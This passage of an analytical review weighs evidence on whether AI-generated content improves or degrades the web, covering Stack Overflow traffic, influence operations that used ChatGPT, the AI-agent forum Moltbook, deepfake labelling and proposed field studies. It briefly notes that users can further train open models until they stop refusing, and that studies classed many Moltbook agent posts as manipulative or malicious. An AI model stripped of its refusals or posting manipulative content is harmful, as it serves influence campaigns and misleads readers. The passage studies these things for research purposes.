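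The loss varies by site. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow but no comparable one in Reddit's programming communities. They suggest that social ties may keep people on Reddit. Someone who visits a forum partly for company has less reason to replace it with a chatbot.

Wikipedia has lost readers too. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It had revised its figures to exclude bots it had previously counted as people. The foundation blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content, and younger people's preference for social video. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donations.

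Page views don't measure how much people write, and the 8% figure has no comparison group. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) provides some better evidence by comparing articles according to how closely ChatGPT could reproduce their content. Among newly created popular articles, views and edits fell more when ChatGPT offered similar material. This suggests that chatbots can reduce contributions as well as readership, at least where they are a close substitute.

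The Pew Research Center study cited earlier tracked about 900 US adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Differences in the kind of search probably explain some of the gap between 8% and 15%, because Google shows summaries more often for questions, and many people who want a quick fact would not have clicked anyway.

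These results mostly concern people asking AI systems for answers, which is a different problem from AI articles and videos filling the web. Programmers could still take their questions to ChatGPT if the web had no AI-generated articles, and those articles would compete with human writers for attention even without chatbots. Summaries on search pages fall between the two, because they are AI-generated content that people see without choosing to ask a chatbot.

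Researchers have much less evidence that AI articles and videos cause people to publish less. The flood of submissions to *Clarkesworld* shows that AI-generated text can block a particular publishing outlet. He and Govindan also found that older sites without much machine text had been publishing less since ChatGPT's release, but falling search traffic or a longer decline in blogging could explain this. The losses at Stack Overflow are a serious reason to worry about what chatbots do to public knowledge, but they aren't good evidence that AI-generated content drives writers away.

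### Readers who look for known authors

Some people expect AI content to push readers towards human authors. In *The robots will make us more human*, a forecast for 2024, Golis predicted that a flood of AI spam would drive people from the big platforms to small communities where they expect good faith. He also thought it would make distinctive writing stand out and help independent journalists who are paid directly by their readers.

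Human authorship may be becoming a selling point. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. In March the newsletter platform Substack reported more than five million paid subscriptions, most of them to named writers. But Substack was growing quickly before ChatGPT, and its readers may be paying for a favourite columnist without thinking about AI.

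The lower cancellation rate at Süddeutsche Zeitung is the better evidence, because Campante and colleagues assigned the quizzes at random. But it comes from an established newspaper, so it provides little evidence about whether readers would look for an unknown human writer. Golis's prediction that the big platforms would become unending streams of noise is less well supported, since AI videos were still a minority in the 2025 audits of TikTok and YouTube.

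## Conditions on which the hopeful view depends

No77e expected a kinder internet only if AI systems were adequately aligned, and later also credited guardrails and the good intentions of people who make AI videos. The prediction also depends on feeds not rewarding hostility and on people being able to tell when something that looks like a record of real events is AI-made.

### Refusing harmful requests

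The hopeful view depends on effective guardrails, because a model that does whatever its users ask will write abuse as easily as advice. Developers can also ban users who break the rules.

Refusals sometimes work, but one chatbot's refusal is a small obstacle to a large covert operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused when a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), these operations used AI models to create and edit content, and thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms.

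Many requests also give a model no obvious reason to refuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, write code for automatic logins, extract usernames from text and remove links. A marketing assistant might make the same requests, so OpenAI has to look at what an account does over time to recognise the campaign.

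Developers lose most of this control when they release a model openly for anyone to download and run on their own computer. They can't see the requests or ban the user. The user can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. Openly released models are also capable enough for much of this work. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after some help from a second model.

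Guardrails may still matter more for video. In the test by Liang and colleagues, the open model's clips were much easier to recognise than those from a commercial model, whose developer can block requests. That advantage will disappear if open video models catch up, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence that it exists.

### Who is behind the accounts

Weak guardrails would do less damage if nearly everyone who used AI meant well. Developers' threat reports are a useful source on people who don't, because developers can see what these users asked the AI for as well as what they posted. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. These included scams and hacking as well as covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are.

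More cases followed in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers at least four covert influence operations. In June the company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had targeted American debates about AI (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026)). In August it banned accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

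The February report also says that operators typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. This fits the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that propagandists find it harder to reach people than to produce falsehoods.

The reports give a minimum number of malicious users, because they cover only the people OpenAI caught and leave out anyone using an open model. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its enforcement works. Even so, the true number could be many times higher and still be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

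A tiny fraction of users can produce a large share of the content, though. Suppose 1,000 people run AI accounts and ten of them are malicious. If each of the ten posts 100 times as much as each of the others, they produce 1,000 posts for every 990 from everyone else, or about half of the total. The group of 18 mass-publishing websites in He and Govindan's data suggests that such differences in output occur.

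Good intentions may also be the wrong test, because content made without malice can still misinform people. During the trial of the music producer Sean Combs, 26 YouTube channels published roughly 900 fake AI-generated news videos, according to an analysis cited by Search Engine Journal. The videos gathered nearly 70 million views within days. Their makers may have had nothing against anyone involved and simply wanted the views.

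### Romania's annulled election

One reader objected to No77e by citing Romania's annulled 2024 election. The election is weak evidence about generative AI because the reported influence campaign relied on bot accounts and automated advertising.

The operators may have used a chatbot to write comments for some of those accounts. That would have saved them some typing, but it would not explain how the campaign reached so many people. Generative AI's role is therefore unproven, and the campaign could have worked without it.

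Romania is a better example of operators with bad intentions. A model that writes a different comment for each account is obviously useful to anyone running thousands of accounts, and models have improved since 2024.

### A simulated network of partisans

A feed can also turn nasty if a platform shows people the worst of what well-behaved models write. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple social network of 500 AI users to find out whether familiar social media problems appear without elaborate ranking. Each user had a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey, including party, religion and income. At each of 10,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a randomly chosen user would post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

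The users mostly followed people from their own party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

The measure of cross-party following runs from −1, when nobody follows anyone from the other party, to 1, when nobody follows anyone from their own. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts.

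In Larooij and Törnberg's study, each user saw ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers whose posts had already attracted many reposts. The basic feed therefore promoted popular posts, so Larooij and Törnberg's claim that these patterns emerged without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right.

When the researchers showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the most popular user's following fell from an average of 203 to 56. But users still followed their own party just as much, and more partisan users had a slightly bigger advantage in attracting attention than before. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning greatly weakened that advantage and lowered the share of ties within parties to about 87%, although attention became a little more concentrated.

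This gives reason to doubt that AI users will behave better simply because they are AI. But their partisanship came from the personas, and models may exaggerate the people they imitate. The study didn't include a network of agents without assigned politics, which would have shown how much the structure contributes by itself. It also measured who followed whom and whose posts spread, not whether the posts were hostile.

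### Reddit's design with AI authors

Moltbook comes closer to that missing comparison. It opened in January 2026 as a copy of Reddit for AI agents, with the same kind of communities, votes and comment threads. A person registers an agent, usually with a persona, and the agent then regularly fetches an instruction file from the site and follows it. If the structure of a platform determined how its users behave, posts on Moltbook should read much like posts on Reddit.

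Moltbook's posts and comments are much less angry than Reddit's. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared almost 74,000 posts and comments from five Moltbook communities with about 190,000 from Reddit communities of the same names. Angry words were 77% rarer in Moltbook's posts and 81% rarer in its comments. Chakraborty and colleagues measured an average toxicity of 0.108 on Reddit, 0.035 among persona-based agents in their own simulation and 0.013 on Moltbook, although the Moltbook threads covered different subjects.

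Moltbook's agents also write less warmly than Reddit's users. Goyal and colleagues found that positive words and words about other people were each 31% rarer in Moltbook's posts than in Reddit's. The two sites' language differed most overall in the community for confiding personal troubles. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, rated Moltbook as more positive than Reddit. Both results can be right, because negative words were rarer on Moltbook by an even larger margin. In Goyal and colleagues' sample, the share of positive words exceeded the share of negative words by 2.2 percentage points on Moltbook and 1.7 on Reddit.

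A calm tone can also hide harmful content. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) sorted about 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments by risk. It classified only 3.1% as toxic, but 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. The sorting was rough, because an algorithm gave each item the label of the most similar group of human-checked examples. The study didn't sort a human forum the same way, so we don't know whether Reddit would do better.

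Zerhoudi and colleagues studied six changes to Moltbook's instruction file and concluded that the instructions drive how much agents post, while the underlying models drive how they sound. When the site limited what new agents could do on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to four. Around 1 March, a new version of the file instructed agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. But the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary lasted through all six changes. The changes came close together and many agents were joining at the time, so the individual effects are uncertain, but the contrast between volume and style is plausible.

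Some patterns probably come from networks in general. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that a few agents did much of the posting and that short chains of contacts connected most agents, as on human networks. Its author points out that such patterns can arise whoever the users are. The agents reproduced human conversation much less well. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found far fewer two-way exchanges than on Reddit, and in the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, 91% of agents who started a thread never returned to it.

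Moltbook therefore supports the idea that an AI author's character affects a platform's tone more than the platform's design does. It hardly tests what happens when a feed rewards hostility, though, because more than 97% of comments received no upvotes and the agents had no lasting memory of what had succeeded. By contrast, a person running AI accounts on X can see which posts spread and tell the model to write more like them.

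### How far people shaped Moltbook

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of this. Agents were supposed to check the site at regular intervals, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign that someone was prompting them by hand. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours give more than 1.4.

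Li applied this measure to 9,838 agents with at least five posts. About 15% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site went offline for 44 hours and then required owners to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it came back, 88% had irregular timing, which is consistent with people actively running them.

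The 55% may still be too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that on 5 February, about halfway through Li's two weeks of data, Moltbook told agents to check the site every half-hour instead of every few hours. An agent that posted every four hours for eight days and then every half-hour for six days would score about 1.2, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced even if no person had intervened. Li also found no link between irregular timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language.

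Other evidence leaves little doubt that people played a large part in Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that activity rose and fell with the time of day in the operators' time zones. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists who found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

This matters less for tone than for subject matter. Someone who tells an agent to start a religion usually leaves the wording to the model, so the calm language is probably the model's own. It is much harder to learn from Moltbook what agents would talk about if people left them alone.

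### How often platforms label AI content

The hopeful view depends on people recognising AI content, at least when it looks like a record of real events, and the experiments on video showed that they often can't. An accurate AI-written recipe is just as useful if nobody knows where it came from, but a video of a flood that never happened misleads viewers who don't know it is AI-generated.

People do no better at spotting AI in conversation. After student discussions that Chakraborty and colleagues organised, 66% of participants in groups with ordinary AI agents thought that somebody in their group was an AI, compared with 64% in groups whose agents had personas and 61% in groups without any AI. All the participants had heard beforehand that agents might take part, which probably made them suspicious.

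Labels could help if platforms applied them reliably. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026, using search terms such as "war", "flood" and "deepfake". Three of them then checked a sample of 500 posts for deepfakes, which are media made or altered with AI that could pass as a record of real people or events.

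The researchers found 43 deepfakes in the 400 posts sampled from searches on sensitive subjects. Only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label, added by either the platform or the creator. With so few deepfakes, the true labeling rate for posts like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The typical deepfake in the full sample had about 160,000 views. The researchers probably missed some of the most convincing deepfakes, since five posts in which they saw no clear sign of AI carried an AI label.

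The team also tested the platforms directly. They made 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them 59 times in all. Most of the files carried provenance marks, meaning metadata or watermarks that record how a piece of media was made. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads, or 61%:

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
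| Instagram | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| X | 17 | 7 | 41% |

Two of the 17 files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark. Excluding those two, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. They missed about a third of the uploads that software could have recognised without judging the picture. For example, TikTok says it reads a common type of metadata called C2PA, but it didn't label OpenAI files that contained it.

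Platforms also removed many of the marks from the files, so the next platform has less to detect when someone downloads such a clip and reposts it elsewhere. Some labels are easy to overlook. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in a post's description, which viewers have to open.

Labelling seems to be improving. All four platforms now add some labels automatically. Rijsbosch and colleagues found higher labelling rates than earlier audits, including those by AI Forensics, although the samples differ. The share of YouTube posts with labels rose sharply for uploads from July 2026, shortly after the company introduced a new detection system.

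### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act should make labelling easier. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, it requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. It also requires those who use such a system to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems that were already on the market have until early December. The audit therefore came too early to show what the law will achieve.

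The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake flood video to amuse friends doesn't have to label it, even if strangers later share it as news. People who earn a living from AI videos presumably don't qualify for the exemption, but platforms can't always tell who does. The companies that make the tools aren't exempt, so the video should still carry the invisible mark unless somebody removes it.

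The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't make them compulsory, so platforms' own rules for creators vary. TikTok and YouTube require creators to disclose realistic AI content, Instagram requires this for video and audio but not for still images, and X doesn't require it.

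### What labels do to belief

When platforms label only some deepfakes, viewers learn very little about posts without a label. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 posts are deepfakes, roughly the rate in the audit's sensitive searches, and that platforms label a third of them and no other posts. Of the 964 unlabelled posts, 74 are deepfakes. The share has fallen only from 11% to 7.7%, but a viewer who is used to labels may assume that an unlabelled post is real.

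Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies which found that labels can inform people and help counter misinformation, but can also make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label. Other studies found that labels lowered belief in true claims that used AI content. For example, if a health service illustrates correct advice about vaccines with a labelled AI-generated picture, it might lose some readers' trust because they may think the label applies to the advice as well as the picture.

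Suspecting that AI made something also lowers trust, even without a label. Search Engine Journal reports that the advertising company Raptive surveyed 3,000 American adults and found that trust fell by about half when people believed AI had made something, whether or not it had. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite evidence that labelled posts can get less engagement. Creators who disclose their use of AI can then lose an audience they would have kept by hiding it.

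### Who gets paid

Many people make AI videos for money, so payment rules may influence them more than appeals to honesty. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its rule against paying for repetitive videos, which it now calls "inauthentic content". Channels that use AI can still earn money under this rule. YouTube also shares advertising income from Shorts according to views, which rewards people who can produce many videos cheaply.

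YouTube's enforcement against AI slop has been limited. Kapwing found that 278 of 15,000 trending channels published only AI slop, and estimated that together they earned $117 million a year. Search Engine Journal reports that in January 2026 YouTube closed 11 channels and removed the videos from six others. Even if all 17 were on Kapwing's list, they would make up 6% of it.

TikTok pays creators only for videos at least a minute long, which rules out most AI clips in their usual form. But creators can make longer ones, and the minimum doesn't deter people who plan to sell their accounts.

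Refusing to pay for AI videos can also give a platform a reason to keep showing them. Jim Louderback, who edits a newsletter about online creators, estimates that YouTube pays creators about $41 of every $100 it earns from video advertising. If 30% of views moved to AI channels that didn't qualify for payment, the creators' share would fall to about $29, and YouTube would keep the difference. The AI channels would have less reason to make videos, but YouTube would earn more from each one people watched.

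Viewers have some influence over YouTube's recommendations through surveys, dislikes and clicks on "not interested", though the company hasn't said how much each counts. Some Reddit users in Li and Banks's study found that the "not interested" button didn't keep AI videos away. A setting to hide all AI content would be simpler, but it could hide only videos the platform had recognised as AI-made.

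## Studies that would settle the question

Supporters and critics of AI content can each cite evidence, partly because nobody has fairly compared AI and human content where people come across it. Researchers could now run several studies that would narrow the disagreement about quality and side effects. The worry about human influence is harder to test, and part of the dispute is about what people value.

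### A blind comparison of AI and human items

In the most obvious missing study, people would check AI and human items on the same topics for errors and hostility, without knowing who made them. This would directly test whether A exceeds H, which neither the small error check by Dolezal and colleagues nor the video audits could do.

Studies should match AI-written items with similar human-written ones, because people use AI for some kinds of content more than others. For example, they could compare a hotel's AI-written home page with one that a person wrote for a similar hotel with a similar number of visitors. This would show whether AI makes more errors than people when doing the same job. But if AI text is most common on subjects where errors are frequent, such as food supplements, matching will hide that. Researchers should therefore also report the unmatched error rates, which show whether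 the AI content that people publish has more errors overall.

The study doesn't have to be enormous. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in the two groups, the number of claims needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called the study's power, at 80%. For error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 claims per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 435.

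This assumes that claims are independent, but a writer who gets one date wrong is probably more likely to get others wrong. If each page supplies m claims and the correlation between claims on the same page is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many claims. With five claims a page and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many, or about 780 claims from 156 pages in each group. The 0.2 is a guess that a small pilot could check.

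| Error rates to tell apart | Independent claims per group | Claims per group at five a page | Pages per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 780 | 156 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,210 | 3,980 | 800 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,750 | 12,100 | 2,430 |

The study in the first row is clearly feasible, since it needs only about 50% more claims than Dolezal and colleagues may have checked. The last row is a problem for the hopeful view, because if AI is only slightly more accurate than people, proving it would take a very large study.

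Sorting pages incorrectly would make the two groups look more alike. If AI had written 15% of the pages in the "human" group, the error rate there would be 0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% = 5.75% instead of 5%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 5 to 4.25 percentage points, and the study would need about 45% more claims to detect it.

Checkers should count unverifiable claims separately from false ones. After checking all the items, they could also guess whether AI wrote each one, which would show if their verdicts followed their suspicions. A group of ordinary readers should look for errors without help, since critics say the fluency of AI text makes its mistakes hard to notice.

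Fewer errors and less hostility in the AI items would support the main premise of the hopeful view. More errors, or errors that readers missed more often, would support the critics. A mixed result, with the AI items less hostile but also less accurate, is quite possible. Even if the AI items did better on every measure, that would not show whether human content gets worse as AI content spreads.

### A sample of what people see

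A comparison of items also needs to be weighted by exposure, so researchers need records of what people saw and for how long.

Researchers can get viewing histories by asking users for them. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos more efficiently, paid 100 TikTok users $15 each to share about six months of viewing history. The median history contained 46,600 different videos, and participants saw an average of 332 a day. That is too many to check by eye, but researchers could draw a random sample from each history and give more weight to videos that the person watched for longer.

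Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise than checking more videos from each person. If AI-generated videos made up 20% of views, and the correlation between videos in the same person's feed were 0.1, checking 50 videos from each of 100 people would give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Checking the same number of videos, but ten from each of 500 people, would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points.

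Missing videos are a more serious problem. *SILC* could retrieve details for only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million videos in the histories, because some had been deleted or had become inaccessible. If AI had made 20% of the retrieved videos, its true share of all the videos could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the missing ones were AI-made, to 46%, if all were. Platforms do remove AI accounts, so the share may well be different among the missing videos.

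Researchers can ask people to judge videos as they watch them. For *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 people use a browser-based tool to mark the videos in their own feeds that they considered political. A similar tool could ask whether a video is AI-made and whether its claims seem true, and save a copy of the video for experts to check. The participants would still be volunteers, and the tool would miss the many people who watch TikTok only on their phones.

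The platforms themselves have better records. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) mentions individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of the platforms' own experiments. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge and study a "systemic risk" in the EU. Such risks include harm to elections, public health or minors, but a study of whether AI videos are more pleasant than human ones might not qualify.

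This route has been slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal became available. The Irish regulator turned the team down in February, partly because its members hadn't sufficiently proved that they could keep the data secure or that they were independent of commercial interests. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's conference notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Once researchers get access, they will need the videos as well as the platforms' AI labels, because the labels miss many AI videos.

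Data on what people see online would support the hopeful view if the AI items people spend time on were more accurate and less hostile than the human items in the same feeds. It would support the critics if harmful AI items made up a large share of viewing, or if a small group such as teenagers or older people saw many of them. If AI items accounted for only a few per cent of viewing time, both sides would have exaggerated the direct effect of AI content so far.

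### Why test accounts are a weaker substitute

Many audits use accounts researchers create, because these are cheap and need nobody's permission. In Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, 59% of the videos shown to a new TikTok account were AI slop. The test covered 500 videos, and Kapwing's reviewers judged by eye what counted as slop, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. Minute Mirror's headline, *60% of TikTok videos are AI-generated, report reveals*, applied the finding to all of TikTok.

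Because the test uses new accounts, it measures what TikTok recommends to users who have no friends or history on the app and who watch whatever the researchers choose. Most viewing is probably by regular users, whose feeds reflect months of watching and skipping.

AI can make test accounts more lifelike. Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024 for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). GPT-4o controlled the accounts, using 14 personas based on American census and survey data. For each post, it chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's recommended feed contained more toxic and polarising posts than its chronological one, which counts against any view that depends on feeds not rewarding hostility.

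These accounts still differed from people in ways that could affect their feeds. The instructions nudged each agent to act on at least one in every five posts, and the time an agent spent on a post depended on how long the model took to answer, not on interest. Test accounts are useful for learning how a ranking system responds when one detail changes, such as a user's stated age, but they can't show how much AI content people watch.

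### Randomly changing real feeds

To learn how AI content affects the people who see it, researchers would have to randomly add AI items to some people's feeds or remove them from others', then compare the groups after several weeks. None of the studies above would measure those effects.

Researchers could adapt the method that Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) to change people's feeds on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the team's server before displaying it. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and the team targeted posts with at least four of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape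 Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the design and results in detail.

The trial ran in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with normal feeds, some participants spent a week with the hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, others saw 23% more such posts than their own control group. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised this rating by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. The 2.1-point rise is about as large as the decline in warmth across American society over three years.

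People also felt less angry and less sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found no clear effect on emotions in the survey after the trial. Most participants didn't notice that the extension had changed anything, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The trial didn't distinguish AI posts from human ones, so we can't use it to judge which kind people are better off seeing. But it does show that a modest change to a feed can affect people within a week and that outsiders can measure the effect.

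In a version for AI content, the researchers would have to decide what replaces each AI item they remove. Replacing it with a human-made item on the same subject would test whether AI content is better or worse than its human equivalent. Letting the rest of the feed move up would test whether AI content crowds out other things. The two designs could give different results. For example, removing AI cat videos might not affect people who get human-made cat videos instead, but might make others angrier because political arguments move up their feeds.

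The trial would also need to be larger than the one by Piccardi and colleagues. Their comparison of people shown fewer hostile posts with controls included 727 people in total, enough to detect a change of about 2.8 points with 80% power. Most AI items are milder than those posts, so removing them may have a smaller effect. Detecting a one-point change would take about 5,700 people. If the software recognised only half the AI items, removing them would have about half the effect, and the trial would need roughly four times as many people. Since no detector works reliably on short videos, a first trial should probably use text.

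Researchers should measure mood, hostility, knowledge of recent events (with a quiz) and the ability to tell true reports from false ones. The test of that ability has to include true reports, because AI fakes may make people more suspicious of those too. Suppose someone believes 80% of true reports and 30% of false ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If AI fakes make her more suspicious, she might believe 65% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. She would then fall for fewer fakes, but the gap would narrow to 45 points.

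Optimists expect people who see more AI items to be better informed and less hostile, or at least no worse informed. Critics expect them to become worse at telling true reports from false ones and to spend less time on human work. Participants should agree to the changes beforehand, as they did in the trial on X, and researchers shouldn't add harmful fakes just to test their effects.

A trial that changes a few thousand readers' feeds can't show whether human writers stop writing, because it hardly affects any writer's audience. Researchers would have to assign whole communities at random. For example, they could have 30 hobby forums allow AI posts and 30 ban them, then count the questions people ask and answer over a year. A fall in human contributions where AI posts were allowed would strongly support the critics. If contributions held steady or rose, that would answer one of the main objections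 to the hopeful view.

Such experiments may be easier to run on open platforms. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, explain that the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own apps, recommendation feeds and moderation services. Researchers could offer one group a feed without AI posts and another the same feed with them, without negotiating with the company. But Bluesky's users may differ from TikTok's.

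The tool in *Outer Limits* (2026) could help with narrower questions. It places different versions of a post or comment inside Reddit's real interface, so researchers could show the same comment with and without an AI label. This would separate the effect of the words from the effect of suspecting that AI wrote them.

### New rules, new settings and removed channels

Companies and governments sometimes change the amount or visibility of AI content for their own reasons. Researchers can treat these changes as natural experiments by comparing people or creators a change affected with similar ones it didn't.

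If the labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act lead platforms to label more deepfakes there than elsewhere, researchers could test whether people in the EU become better at telling real clips from fake ones. An improvement would support the hopeful view, which depends on people recognising realistic AI content. If people instead began to doubt real footage or to trust any fake that lacked a label, the result would support the critics. The comparison would fail if platforms added the same labels worldwide, because there would be no unaffected group to compare against.

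In November 2025, TikTok introduced a setting that lets users see more or less AI content. If TikTok released it in stages, researchers could compare users who got it in the first week with those who got it in the fourth, since the timing would have little to do with taste. Comparing users who chose to see less AI content with everyone else would be misleading, because the first group already disliked AI videos. TikTok may also have tested the setting on randomly chosen users, and the Digital Services Act allows researchers to request the results of such tests.

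Mass removals could show whether AI channels take viewers from human-run channels. Suppose YouTube closes a group of AI animal channels. Over the next month, weekly views of human-run animal channels rise from 100,000 to 112,000, while views of human-run cooking channels, whose audience hardly overlaps, rise from 100,000 to 104,000. The general trend explains 4,000 of the animal channels' extra views, so the removal may have caused the other 8,000.

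If human creators gained viewers after a platform removed AI channels, and then made more videos, the critics would be right about crowding out. If the viewers moved to angrier human-made videos, that would support No77e's claim that AI slop is better than the average post. If they moved to other AI channels, that would suggest real demand for such videos. The 17 YouTube channels that Search Engine Journal reported on in January were probably too few for a clear answer, and a platform may also change its ranking system when it removes channels.

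### Measuring human influence

Gradual disempowerment needs other measures, because AI content could pass all of these tests while people's influence shrank.

One study could track who originates the ideas that spread most widely. Each year, researchers could randomly pick a few hundred popular jokes, arguments, songs and policy proposals, trace each one back as far as possible, and record whether a person or a model came up with it. Many cases would be unclear, as they were on Moltbook, where people had prompted some of the agents. Rating the person's contribution on a scale would work better than using two categories, since a person who asks for "a funny song about trains" contributes less than one who writes the chorus.

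Researchers could also check whether AI systems select what people would select by having people and popular recommendation systems rank the same 1,000 stories every year. If the two rankings drifted apart while AI did more of the selecting, culture would be moving away from people's tastes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If the rankings stayed similar, their argument would be much weaker.

The most important measure may be whether people can reverse a trend they dislike. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on individual TikTok feeds, using accounts they controlled. Marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective way to see less of a topic, but the option is hard to find. When the accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic took over many of their feeds again. Someone who wants less of a topic may therefore have to keep marking videos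 indefinitely.

Researchers could run the same test on a whole society. They could use surveys to identify changes that most people dislike, such as AI replies to letters they send to a newspaper, and then record how long complaints, boycotts or laws take to reverse them. If reversals took longer each year or stopped happening, that would be strong evidence of disempowerment. It would be reassuring if people regularly succeeded in reversing the changes they disliked.

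No short trial can rule out gradual disempowerment, because the predicted changes are slow. If the share of popular ideas that come from people fell by 2% of its current level each year, it would fall by only about 0.2% during a six-week trial, too little to detect. After 30 years it would be 45% lower. The treatment and control groups would also live in the same wider culture, because the trial wouldn't change their friends, schools or newspapers.

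However, a prediction is hard to take seriously if no early evidence can count against it. People who hold this view should say in advance which measures they expect to worsen and by when. If AI's share of content kept growing for ten years while people still came up with most of the popular ideas and reversed trends they disliked, they should worry much less.

### Disagreements that data can't settle

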